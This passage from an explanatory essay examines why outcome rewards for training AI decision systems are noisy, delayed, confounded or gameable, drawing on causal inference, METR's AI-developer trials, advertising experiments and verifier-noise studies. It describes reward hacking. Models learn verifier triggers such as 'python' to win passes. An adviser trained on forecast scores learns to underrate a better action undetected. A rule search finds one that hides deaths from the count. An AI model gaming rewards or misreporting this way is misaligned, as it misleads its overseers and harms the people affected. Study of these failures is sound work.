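| 40% | −0.44 | +0.72 | −0.09 | −0.73 |

The correct forecast of 70% never scores best on a single event. If the event happens, training pushes the model hardest towards 90%, and if it doesn't, towards 40%. The 70% forecast scores best only across many similar events. Training also reinforces the reasoning behind the highest-scoring forecast, whether or not it was sound. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), warns that models may learn to rationalise outcomes.

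The last column follows the original GRPO recipe, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. There, the overconfident 90% forecast does best even on average. The scores are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without it. Most later work on forecasting leaves the division out.

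In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured how much the noise itself harms learning. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One model was rewarded for coming close to the true number. Another got a reward based on a single random draw, which came out as 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the model trained on true numbers solved about 75% of the problems. The model trained on random draws solved about 65%, slightly fewer than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. When Levy trained on real resolved questions, the models ended up answering 50% to everything. However, these runs used the division by the standard deviation, which Levy has since written weakens the results. The later successes without the division suggest that the noise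 slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

Single outcomes are so noisy that it can take hundreds of events to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 60% about events with a true chance of 70%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but on any single event it is 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't. It takes about 340 such events for the average lead to reach twice the standard error. A hospital may discharge that many patients in a week or two, but a country that elects a president every four years would need more than a thousand years to hold that many elections. For rare events, Lee and colleagues recommend using the market price as the training target, since it is an estimate of the probability. But a model trained only to match the market would struggle to beat it.

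### The event doesn't depend on the forecast

Using past events removes the wait for an outcome, because the event would have turned out the same whatever the model answered. *Future-as-Label* describes such outcomes as "independent of the model". One recorded outcome can therefore be used to score any number of forecasts, by any version of the model, at any later time. The exceptions are forecasts that people act on, because those can change the outcome.

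When there are enough comparable past events, training on them removes the feedback delay, and the reward is the outcome itself. The hospital could use the deaths in its archive to train a model to predict which patients will die within 30 days, without relying on readmissions as a surrogate. A model that could identify the patients most likely to die would help doctors decide when to discharge each patient.

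The hospital's system, however, has to choose a rule, and the choice affects who dies. The archive records whether a patient who went home last March died, so it can be used to grade eight different forecasts about that patient. But eight versions of the discharge rule would have led to eight different sets of deaths, and the archive contains only the deaths under the rule the hospital was using. A model trained on the archive could learn to predict each patient's risk of death under that rule, which had a 3.0% death rate, with excellent calibration. If a new version would raise the rate to 3.6%, the reward wouldn't reflect the increase, because nobody in the archive went home under the new version. Learning to predict deaths might still help a model choose better rules, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does.

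## How can an action be scored against what would have happened without it?

To score the new discharge rule by its consequences, the hospital has to compare two outcomes for the same patient, one under each rule. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the standard version of the idea, which he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. If Y_new is a patient's outcome under the new rule and Y_old the same patient's outcome under the old one, then

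effect of the new rule on this patient = Y_new − Y_old

Four invented patients show the difficulty.

| Patient | Rule the hospital used | Dies under the old rule? | Dies under the new rule? | Effect of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | no | ? | ? |
| 2 | new | ? | no | ? |
| 3 | old | yes | ? | ? |
| 4 | new | ? | yes | ? |

The last column is always blank because the effect on a patient depends on her outcomes under both rules, and the hospital can observe only one. Patient 4 went home under the new rule and died. If she would also have died under the old rule, the change made no difference to her, but if she would have lived, the change caused her death. Holland named this inability to observe both outcomes for the same patient the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

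He also warned against concluding that nobody can learn about causes. People who flick a light switch are confident they know what the room would have been like otherwise, because they assume it would have stayed as it was a second earlier. Scientists make the same assumption about well-understood equipment. Training on mathematics problems relies on it too, since the problem is the same in all eight attempts. But doctors can't make a second attempt with a patient who has gone home and died.

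### What randomisation recovers

Holland's other way around the problem gives up on the single patient and asks about the average:

average effect = average of (Y_new − Y_old) = average of Y_new − average of Y_old

The two averages on the right can come from different people. If a coin flip decides which rule applies to each patient, the two groups will on average be alike in everything except the rule, including things nobody measured. Suppose 3.0% of patients die under the old rule and 3.6% under the new one. If the groups are large enough and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, the hospital can conclude that the new rule causes about six extra deaths per thousand patients.

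That is enough for the training loop. The hospital could randomly assign each arriving patient to one of the eight versions of the rule and score each version by its 30-day death rate. The scores would measure consequences, though the hospital would still have to wait for them and use the bad versions on real patients.

The trial would not show what the rule did to any particular patient. Suppose 30 patients per thousand die under the old rule and 36 under the new one. These rates could arise if the new rule causes six deaths and prevents none, or if it causes the deaths of 36 people who would have lived and saves 30 who would have died. A score for a policy applied to many patients can therefore be sound on average, but the trial can't provide a score for a single discharge.

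### A trial of AI coding tools

A trial with software developers shows how much people can misjudge what would have happened otherwise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for each task.

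Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, economists 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. A developer completes each task only once, with AI or without it, so nobody could notice the slowdown by comparing the same task done both ways.

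Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before flipping the coins. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, saved changes or submitted contributions, and found increases of 14% to 51%. But a developer with an AI tool may write longer code that does the same job, or split one contribution into several, so those counts can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues' result covers only experienced developers working on large projects they knew well, using the tools of early 2025, and they did not claim that it would hold for other developers or later models.

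METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who did other work while an AI agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

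METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that the raw figures understate the gain, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The coin flips were as fair as in the first trial, but they could only be used on tasks that developers were willing to leave to chance. The more valuable people think an action is, the harder it is to find anyone who will go without it. A hospital would face the same refusals if its doctors had become convinced that the new discharge rule worked.

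METR has considered alternatives including shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that everybody does, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last would stop people from holding back tasks but would lose even more of the developers who refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. METR's *Featured Research* page reports a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work with AI, and adds that there are reasons to doubt the size of the figure. One reason is that the survey asks people to estimate how they would have done without AI, and the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt.

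### Decisions that come only once

A trial needs a group to randomise over. Sixteen developers had 246 tasks between them, but a hospital decides only once whether to merge with its neighbour. Suppose it would earn 10 million a year after merging and 9 million alone, so the true effect is 1 million. The hospital could decide by flipping a fair coin, but this would not give a useful estimate of the effect. The standard estimate is twice the observed earnings, with a minus sign if the hospital stayed alone. The hospital would therefore get either plus 20 million or minus 18 million. These average to the true effect, but each is 19 million away from it.

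An AI system that advised thousands of organisations could vary its advice at random and pool the results to learn which kinds of advice work better on average, even if each organisation decided only once. This would work to the extent that the decisions were similar. Learning would be slow, because most of the variation in the scores would come from differences between the organisations rather than the advice.

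Some counterfactuals can be worked out without an experiment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score a recommendation against an outside fact, whether or not anyone follows it. If a hospital needed 70 units of blood last week, an order of 50 would have left it 20 short and an order of 80 would have left 10 over. As with forecasts of past events, one recorded number is enough to score every possible order, because the size of the order doesn't change how much blood patients need.

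### Why scoring an adviser's forecasts doesn't help

A decision-maker who will see the outcome of only one of two actions might ask an adviser to forecast the outcomes of both. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts of events that the forecasts don't influence, but here the forecasts determine which action the decision-maker takes.

Suppose action A succeeds half the time and action B one time in ten. An adviser who knows this forecasts each action's chance of success. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast, then grades that forecast against the outcome using the Brier score, where lower is better. If the adviser honestly reports 50% and 10%, the decision-maker takes A, and the adviser scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the adviser instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the decision-maker takes B. The forecast for B is accurate, so the expected score is 0.1 × 0.81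 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The lie about A improves the adviser's expected score but cuts the decision-maker's chance of success from 50% to 10%, and it is never detected because nobody tries A.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. It can arise without any intent to deceive. If a developer trained a language model with this score, versions that underrated A would score better on average, so training would make them more common.

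The flaw is more general than a preference for predictable failures. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses a market of experts to choose between solar and wind power. Each expert earns money by improving on the previous forecast, but the company pays only for forecasts about the investment it makes. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she can expect to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

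### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind rewards honesty about every action only if the decision-maker takes every action with some probability above zero. If the company never takes an action, there is no outcome against which to check forecasts about it. With a single adviser, the rule has negligible exceptions, but always taking the action with the best forecast is never one of them.

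Randomising isn't enough by itself. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of the action taken. For example, if she takes the action with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, she divides the score by 0.9 when she takes the first and by 0.1 when she takes the second.

| Adviser's forecasts | Always take the higher forecast | Take the other 10% of the time | The same, with scores divided by probability |
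|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| A 5%, B 10% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

In the middle column, the lie still gets the better score because the decision-maker rarely tests it. Dividing each score by the probability of the test that produced it gives rarer tests proportionally more weight, so the expected total is the same as if she had taken both actions and scored both forecasts. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students know which questions are more likely to be marked, they neglect the rest, unless a mark on an unlikely question counts for correspondingly more. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same scaling to agents that learn from their scores.

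This method requires the decision-maker to sometimes take an action she believes is worse. Chen and colleagues note that she may even take the worst one. She can make this as unlikely as she wants, but not impossible.

This is tolerable when the worst action is a bad investment. But suppose the hospital is short of staff and has a third option, to send every patient home at once, which would kill 200 people. If it chose this option 1% of the time, it would cause two deaths per decision on average. If it chose it one time in a million, the expected harm would be close to zero, but the forecast would almost never be tested. With one decision a day, the first test would come after about 2,700 years on average, and its score would be multiplied by a million. If the hospital instead rules the option out in advance, it has to know without the adviser that the option is disastrous, and nothing rewards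 the adviser for being right about it.

Chen and colleagues observe that an adviser only has to believe that the decision-maker will randomise. That belief may be enough for a human expert who wants to be paid, but not for training a model, because a model is changed only by the scores it receives.

Another remedy avoids randomising. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who recommends one action and predicts its result. If the Brier score determined the adviser's pay, recommending a harmful action with a certain result would earn more than recommending the best action with an uncertain one. They prove that the only safe basis for the payment is how well things turn out, as if the adviser owned shares in the project. An adviser paid a fixed share of each success expects 0.5 successes from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B, and so earns more by honestly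 recommending A. But the decision-maker can reward accuracy only about the expected value of the recommended action, and learns nothing reliable about the other action.

Rewarding a model with the outcome of its own recommendation is ordinary reinforcement learning. The adviser in Oesterheld and Conitzer's proofs already knows which action is better, but a model in training has to learn this. It gets a score for action B only when it recommends B and someone carries it out, so training again involves trying actions at random.

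Other proposals also weaken the limit without removing it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that when the forecast determines which action is taken, no proper rule can strictly reward accuracy about the actions not taken. But if the best action is known to beat the others by at least some margin, an adviser can be paid a share in the outcome plus a small bonus for accuracy without changing the recommendation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses two or more advisers whose payments sum to zero. Honesty about every action is then the best strategy, provided that the decision-maker takes an action the advisers disagree about whenever there is one. Honest advisers with the same information never disagree, so the decision-maker takes the best action. But if one of them made a small mistake about the effects of sending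 every patient home, the advisers would disagree about that action, and the rule would require the hospital to take it.

### Reusing other people's decisions

The hospital might not have to try bad actions itself if somebody else has already tried them. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of decisions made under another one. Suppose an earlier trial used a coin flip to decide whether each patient went home on day three or day five, and the hospital wants to evaluate a rule that sends patients with a normal temperature home on day three and the rest on day five. For about half the patients, the coin flip matched the rule, and the death rate among those patients is an estimate of the rule's death rate.

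More generally, each record gets a weight:

weight = probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the old policy took it

The estimate is the average of the outcomes, each multiplied by its weight, which here is 2 for patients who match the rule and 0 for the others. The division is the same one that made the adviser's scores fair. The hospital could test all eight versions of the discharge rule on the same records, without waiting 30 days, because the deaths are already on file. With the right records, off-policy evaluation deals with two of the four obstacles, at least for average effects.

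The right records are scarce. If the hospital always followed its old rule, the probability of any other action was zero, and no weighting can make up for the missing cases. Long sequences of choices are also a problem. Suppose each patient in an earlier trial stayed 20 days, and a coin decided every day whether to give a certain drug. A new plan that specifies all 20 choices matches a given record only if all 20 flips came out right, and the chance of that is

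(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

An archive of a million patients would contain about one match, so the estimate would depend entirely on that patient's outcome. If the records come from doctors who agreed with the plan on 90% of days and varied the rest at random, the chance that a record matches the plan on all 20 days is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Off-policy evaluation is therefore much better at judging small changes to existing practice than new plans. Training makes this problem worse because it gradually moves the policy away from the practice in the records.

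Marginalised estimators can avoid the multiplication. They estimate how often the new plan would bring patients into each condition on each day and weight that day's records accordingly, so they don't need patients whose whole history matches the plan. Suppose a patient's condition falls into one of ten categories. With 20 days and two choices a day, there are 400 combinations of day, condition and choice. An archive of 10,000 patients contains 200,000 patient-days, or 500 per combination on average. An analyst can use these to estimate how patients in each condition respond to each choice, then project the plan's results forward from day one.

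This works only if today's category contains everything about the past that matters for the future. If the drug builds up in the body, so that its effect depends on how many doses a patient has had, the categories must include the number of doses, which is still manageable. But if the exact order of all the earlier choices mattered, the categories would have to include it, and the number of combinations would grow as fast as before. The records must also contain enough cases of each choice the plan would make in each condition.

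Both kinds of estimator depend on knowing why the old decisions were made, or at least how likely each one was given what the records contain. That probability is known exactly when a coin flip made the decision, but usually not when a doctor did, because doctors act on things they never write down. Suppose the old rule let doctors choose whether to send each of 10,000 patients home on day three or day five. Half of the patients looked well and half looked frail, but nobody recorded this. Doctors sent most of those who looked well home on day three and kept most of the others until day five.

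| | Home on day 3 | Deaths | Home on day 5 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked well | 4,500 | 90 (2%) | 500 | 5 (1%) |
| Looked frail | 500 | 40 (8%) | 4,500 | 225 (5%) |
| All | 5,000 | 130 (2.6%) | 5,000 | 230 (4.6%) |

Going home on day three is more dangerous for both kinds of patient, but the archive contains only the last row, where day three looks much safer. Since half the patients went home on each day, an off-policy estimator gives every day-three record a weight of 2 and predicts that 2.6% would die if everybody went home on day three. The true figure is 5.0%, the average of 2% and 8%. If the doctors had recorded how each patient looked, the weights would have corrected the estimate.

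The last row does not reveal the missing information. An analyst can calculate how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to reverse the result, but cannot tell whether there was one. A verifier that used this archive would reward versions of the rule for sending patients home on day three. A larger archive would make the wrong figure of 2.6% more precise without correcting it.

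## How can one action's effect be separated from other causes?

Random assignment would have prevented the error in the doctors' archive, but it makes two groups alike only on average. In any actual trial, one group will happen to include more patients who catch flu or live alone, and this may affect the results more than the rule does. The comparison also stops being fair if the new rule affects patients in the control group.

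### How many patients a small effect takes

Suppose a new version of the discharge rule lowers deaths within 30 days from 3.0% to 2.7%, which saves three lives per thousand patients. To plan a trial, statisticians first choose how often it may be wrong. A significance level of 5% means that if the rule made no difference, the trial would report one only 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the rule has the assumed effect, the trial will detect it 80% of the time. Each group then needs about

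n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The square brackets measure how much outcomes vary from patient to patient. For the hospital,

n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0263) / 0.003² ≈ 48,000

A formal proof needs to be checked only once, but the hospital needs about 96,000 patients for a single comparison of two rules. At 250 discharges a week, reaching that number takes more than seven years.

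The size of the effect affects the required sample size most because the formula squares it. Detecting a version that doubled the death rate would take about 750 patients in each group, while detecting one that lowered it from 3.0% to 2.85% would take almost 200,000. Ordinary variation is therefore a modest obstacle early in training, when some versions are much worse than others, and a severe one later, when only small improvements remain. The formula also works only if the outcome occurs in the sample, and the rarest disasters don't.

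### Advertising with millions of customers

Online advertising seems able to provide such samples. A website can randomly choose who sees an advertisement, and a retailer can record what each person buys. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. Most campaigns reached hundreds of thousands of people or more.

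The typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to return a profit of 25%. Sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. By the same reasoning as for the hospital, detecting an increase of 35 cents takes about 720,000 people in each group. Detecting that increase would only show that the advertisements had some effect. Telling a 25% profit from breaking even means detecting a difference of 7 cents, a fifth as large, so it takes 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group.

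Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return. None could distinguish a 10% return from zero, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, even after Lewis and Rao used customers' past purchases and other records to remove some of the variation. They also found that similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if results are too noisy for firms to tell whether their budgets are wrong.

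Advertising is an extreme case because each advertisement costs so little that a tiny effect is enough to pay for it. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Many decisions have larger effects than an advertisement, but few can be tested on a million randomly assigned customers.

### How far adjustment can miss

Most advertisers compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, adjusting for the differences they know about, rather than run experiments. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested how well this works using 15 randomised experiments that Facebook ran in 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. The experiments gave the true effect. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover the same effect by comparing the remaining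 users who had seen the advertisement with those who hadn't. They measured the effect as lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised purchases among the people who saw it.

In one experiment with 25.5 million Facebook users, an advertisement's true lift was 73%. Comparing people who had seen the advertisement with people who hadn't gave an estimate of 316%, because Facebook shows advertisements to people who are likely to buy. Matching people by age and gender lowered the estimate to 222%. With all the available data on users and their activity, most methods gave estimates between 74% and 100%, which is close enough to be useful.

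Another experiment had a true lift of 2.4%, and the closest estimate was 1,306%. In a third, the true lift was also 2.4%, but the estimates that used more than age and gender were all negative. In seven of the 14 experiments that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. An advertiser without a control group could not have told these cases apart, because in every experiment the adjusted groups matched well on the characteristics Facebook had recorded.

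More data and better methods didn't solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. Their best method was double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees an advertisement and who buys.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median estimate without the control group |
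|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% |

The relative error was largest for purchases, the outcome advertisers care about most. Lewis and Rao's figures suggest why small effects are so hard to estimate accurately. A campaign with a 25% return explains about 0.0005% of the variation in sales, so an overlooked factor that explained 0.01% would account for almost twenty times as much.

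Adjustment doesn't always fail. Gordon and colleagues mention that newer methods reproduced the results of a well-known job-training experiment, which older methods could not. Advertising differs because an algorithm picks the audience using detailed data on each person's behaviour. Gordon and colleagues expect the same difficulty in other fields as those fields adopt such algorithms.

An AI system that chose each patient's discharge date would be an algorithm of this kind. Its developer could have it choose partly at random and store the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs. Advertising platforms typically don't do this. According to *Close Enough?*, they would have to store the details of every auction that decides who sees which advertisement, and the cost is hard to justify. A discharge system would have less to store because it makes far fewer decisions.

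### When the control group is affected too

Even a large randomised trial gives a wrong estimate of an action's effect if one participant's treatment affects another's outcome, which statisticians call interference. If the new discharge rule frees beds and nurses, patients under the old rule will get better care as well. Deaths may then fall in both groups, and the difference between the groups will not include this shared benefit.

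In a market, interference can reverse an experiment's result. Suppose a town has ten similar hotels, and an AI pricing agent considers raising the price of a room from 100 to 110. To test the idea, it raises the price at five randomly chosen hotels. Some guests move to the hotels still charging 100.

| | Rooms sold per hotel | Revenue per hotel |
|---|---|---|
| All ten charge 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| In the trial, the five that charge 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
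| In the trial, the five that charge 110 | 40 | 4,400 |
| All ten charge 110 | 48 | 5,280 |

The trial shows the higher price losing 1,600 per hotel. But if all ten hotels raised the price, guests would have no cheaper hotel to switch to, and each hotel would gain 280. Testing the price at more hotels in the same town would not correct the error, because every guest who left a hotel charging 110 for one charging 100 would still count twice, as a loss for the first hotel and a gain for the second.

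The usual remedy is to randomise whole towns, so that guests who switch hotels stay within one group. This reduces the sample, since 200 hotels in 20 towns provide only 20 independent comparisons, and it fails if travellers choose between towns. If every hotel in the country uses the agent, there is no untouched hotel to compare with when measuring the agent's effect on prices. A hotel that switched the agent off would still face rivals whose prices the agent sets. Comparing prices before and after the agent arrived would mix its effect with the effects of everything else that changed, such as wages and the number of tourists.

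Gordon and colleagues had to assume that rival advertisers didn't react to the campaigns they studied. This was reasonable because the campaigns were short, unannounced and hard for rivals to see. But an agent that sets prices for all the rivals would see every change immediately.

### Learning from scores that are often wrong

A training run can use less reliable scores than a trial can, as long as they point the right way more often than not. Suppose the verifier tests each version of the discharge rule on 1,000 randomly assigned patients and passes it if fewer of them die than among 1,000 patients under the old rule, with ties decided by a coin flip. A version that lowers the death rate to 2.7% should pass, but because of chance it will do so only about 66% of the time, which is the verifier's true-positive rate. A version that raises the death rate to 3.3% should fail, but it will pass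 about 35% of the time, which is the false-positive rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to training with GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with its group's average. The deciding quantity is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

which is 0.31 for the hospital. Good attempts earn an average reward equal to the true-positive rate and bad ones an average equal to the false-positive rate. Subtracting the group's average leaves only the gap between them, which is J. If p is the share of the model's attempts that are bad, then in their simplified model of training p changes at the rate

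dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad attempts die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, bad attempts take over. A positive J changes only how long this takes. When half of the attempts are bad, the hospital's model would learn at about 31% of the speed it would reach with perfect scores.

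A trial with 48,000 patients per version would raise J to about 0.99. But it would need 48 times as many patients as a trial with 1,000 per version, and the update would be only about three times as effective, so small, noisy trials use patients much more efficiently than conclusive ones. Small trials are still slow, because a single hospital with 250 discharges a week would need about eight months to collect 1,000 patients for each of eight versions and the old rule, plus the 30-day wait.

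To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The prediction that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged is less secure, because it assumes unlimited training. In these experiments, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, the trained model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

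### Errors that follow the action

In the model of *Rate or Fate?*, every bad attempt has the same chance of passing by mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys instead. Earlier researchers had trained a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly all wrong, and it had done nearly as well as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When they removed these and trained on the rest, the model's accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

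The same model had produced these wrong answers before training, so it tended to produce them again, and the verifier rewarded it each time. A correct answer to such a problem never matches the key, so the true-positive rate is zero. Zhu and Kang found that algorithms designed for noisy rewards did not make up for this.

In a sample of 600 database questions from a widely used training set, people had made errors in the answers to 372. Training on the original answers gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones.

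Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent disagreement about reward noise disappears once random errors are separated from errors that depend on what the model does. In one study they review, a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed. Without noise, it reached 76%. A much rarer error can do far more damage if the model can learn to cause it.

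*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which the verifier wrongly passes any answer that contains a certain trigger word. The effect depends on how easily the model comes across the word and how reliably the word earns a pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that passed any answer containing "python" left a model with 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

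Some consistent errors are less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines existing mistakes in a set of programming tests that developers use, rather than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that training on these tests raised the model's score in training but didn't change its accuracy on new problems, and that the share of answers wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 updates. They add that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

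How much a flu season distorts the hospital's results depends on how versions of the rule are chosen. If the hospital tests all eight versions at once on randomly assigned patients, flu raises deaths under all of them, and subtracting the group's average removes most of its effect. If it tests the versions in different months, in random order, flu makes some versions look worse than they are, but not the same ones every time, so the model learns more slowly. But if worried doctors always switch to the most cautious version when flu arrives, training will attribute the flu deaths to that version in every round and steadily make the rule less cautious.

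The doctors' archive has the same defect, since it makes the more dangerous discharge day look safer. A verifier that used it to compare the two days would have a J close to −1, because with 10,000 records, random variation would hardly ever reverse the wrong verdict.

Random assignment removes this error, but not errors in how the hospital counts deaths. Suppose the hospital learns of a death only if the patient dies in the city. A version of the rule that sends the sickest patients to nursing homes outside the city would have a low recorded death rate whether or not those patients survived. Random assignment can't correct this, because the rule itself determines which deaths the hospital misses. A search for versions with low recorded death rates would tend to find this one, much as the language model found "python".

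The hospital could trace every patient, wherever they went, and use these complete figures for some of the updates. Gupta and Joshi report a similar experiment on arithmetic. When every tenth update used a fully reliable verifier, the model's improvement was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing a collapse required that verifier at every second update, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

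## How much experience shows that a catastrophe is rare?

The hospital could count its deaths accurately by tracing every patient, but the count would include only deaths that have already happened. Suppose one version of the discharge rule treats a missing temperature reading as normal. Readings are almost never missing, so this version works well for years. Then one night the network that carries the readings fails, and the rule sends home every patient with a fever. Until that night, the version's records look just like those of a version without the flaw. The hospital can still use those records to put an upper limit on how often such nights occur.

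### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

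p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hospital that has gone 365 nights without a disaster can conclude only that disasters occur on fewer than about one night in 122. To show that they occur less than once a century, it would need 300 years without one.

Counting patients instead of nights wouldn't help, because a network failure affects every patient in the hospital on the same night. At 250 discharges a week, a year without a disaster includes 13,000 patients, but a limit of 3 in 13,000 would be valid only if those patients were independent trials. A hundred hospitals using the same rule would collect nights a hundred times as fast, provided their networks fail independently. If they all use one supplier's software, a single faulty update could cause the disaster in all of them, so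 the extra hospitals would add little evidence.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

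Even cars with half the human death rate would often fail this test, because they would have only about a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate. The times in brackets are for the same hundred cars.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
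|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Measuring the injury rate of self-driving cars takes far fewer miles of driving than measuring their death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. As the cars become safer, both rates take longer to measure because there are fewer injuries and deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the death rate before the cars went on sale.

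Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly driven the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. In a post that month, Waymo (2026) put its pace at more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably reached 275 million in July. To pass the test, those miles must also be free of deaths, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. It says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison.

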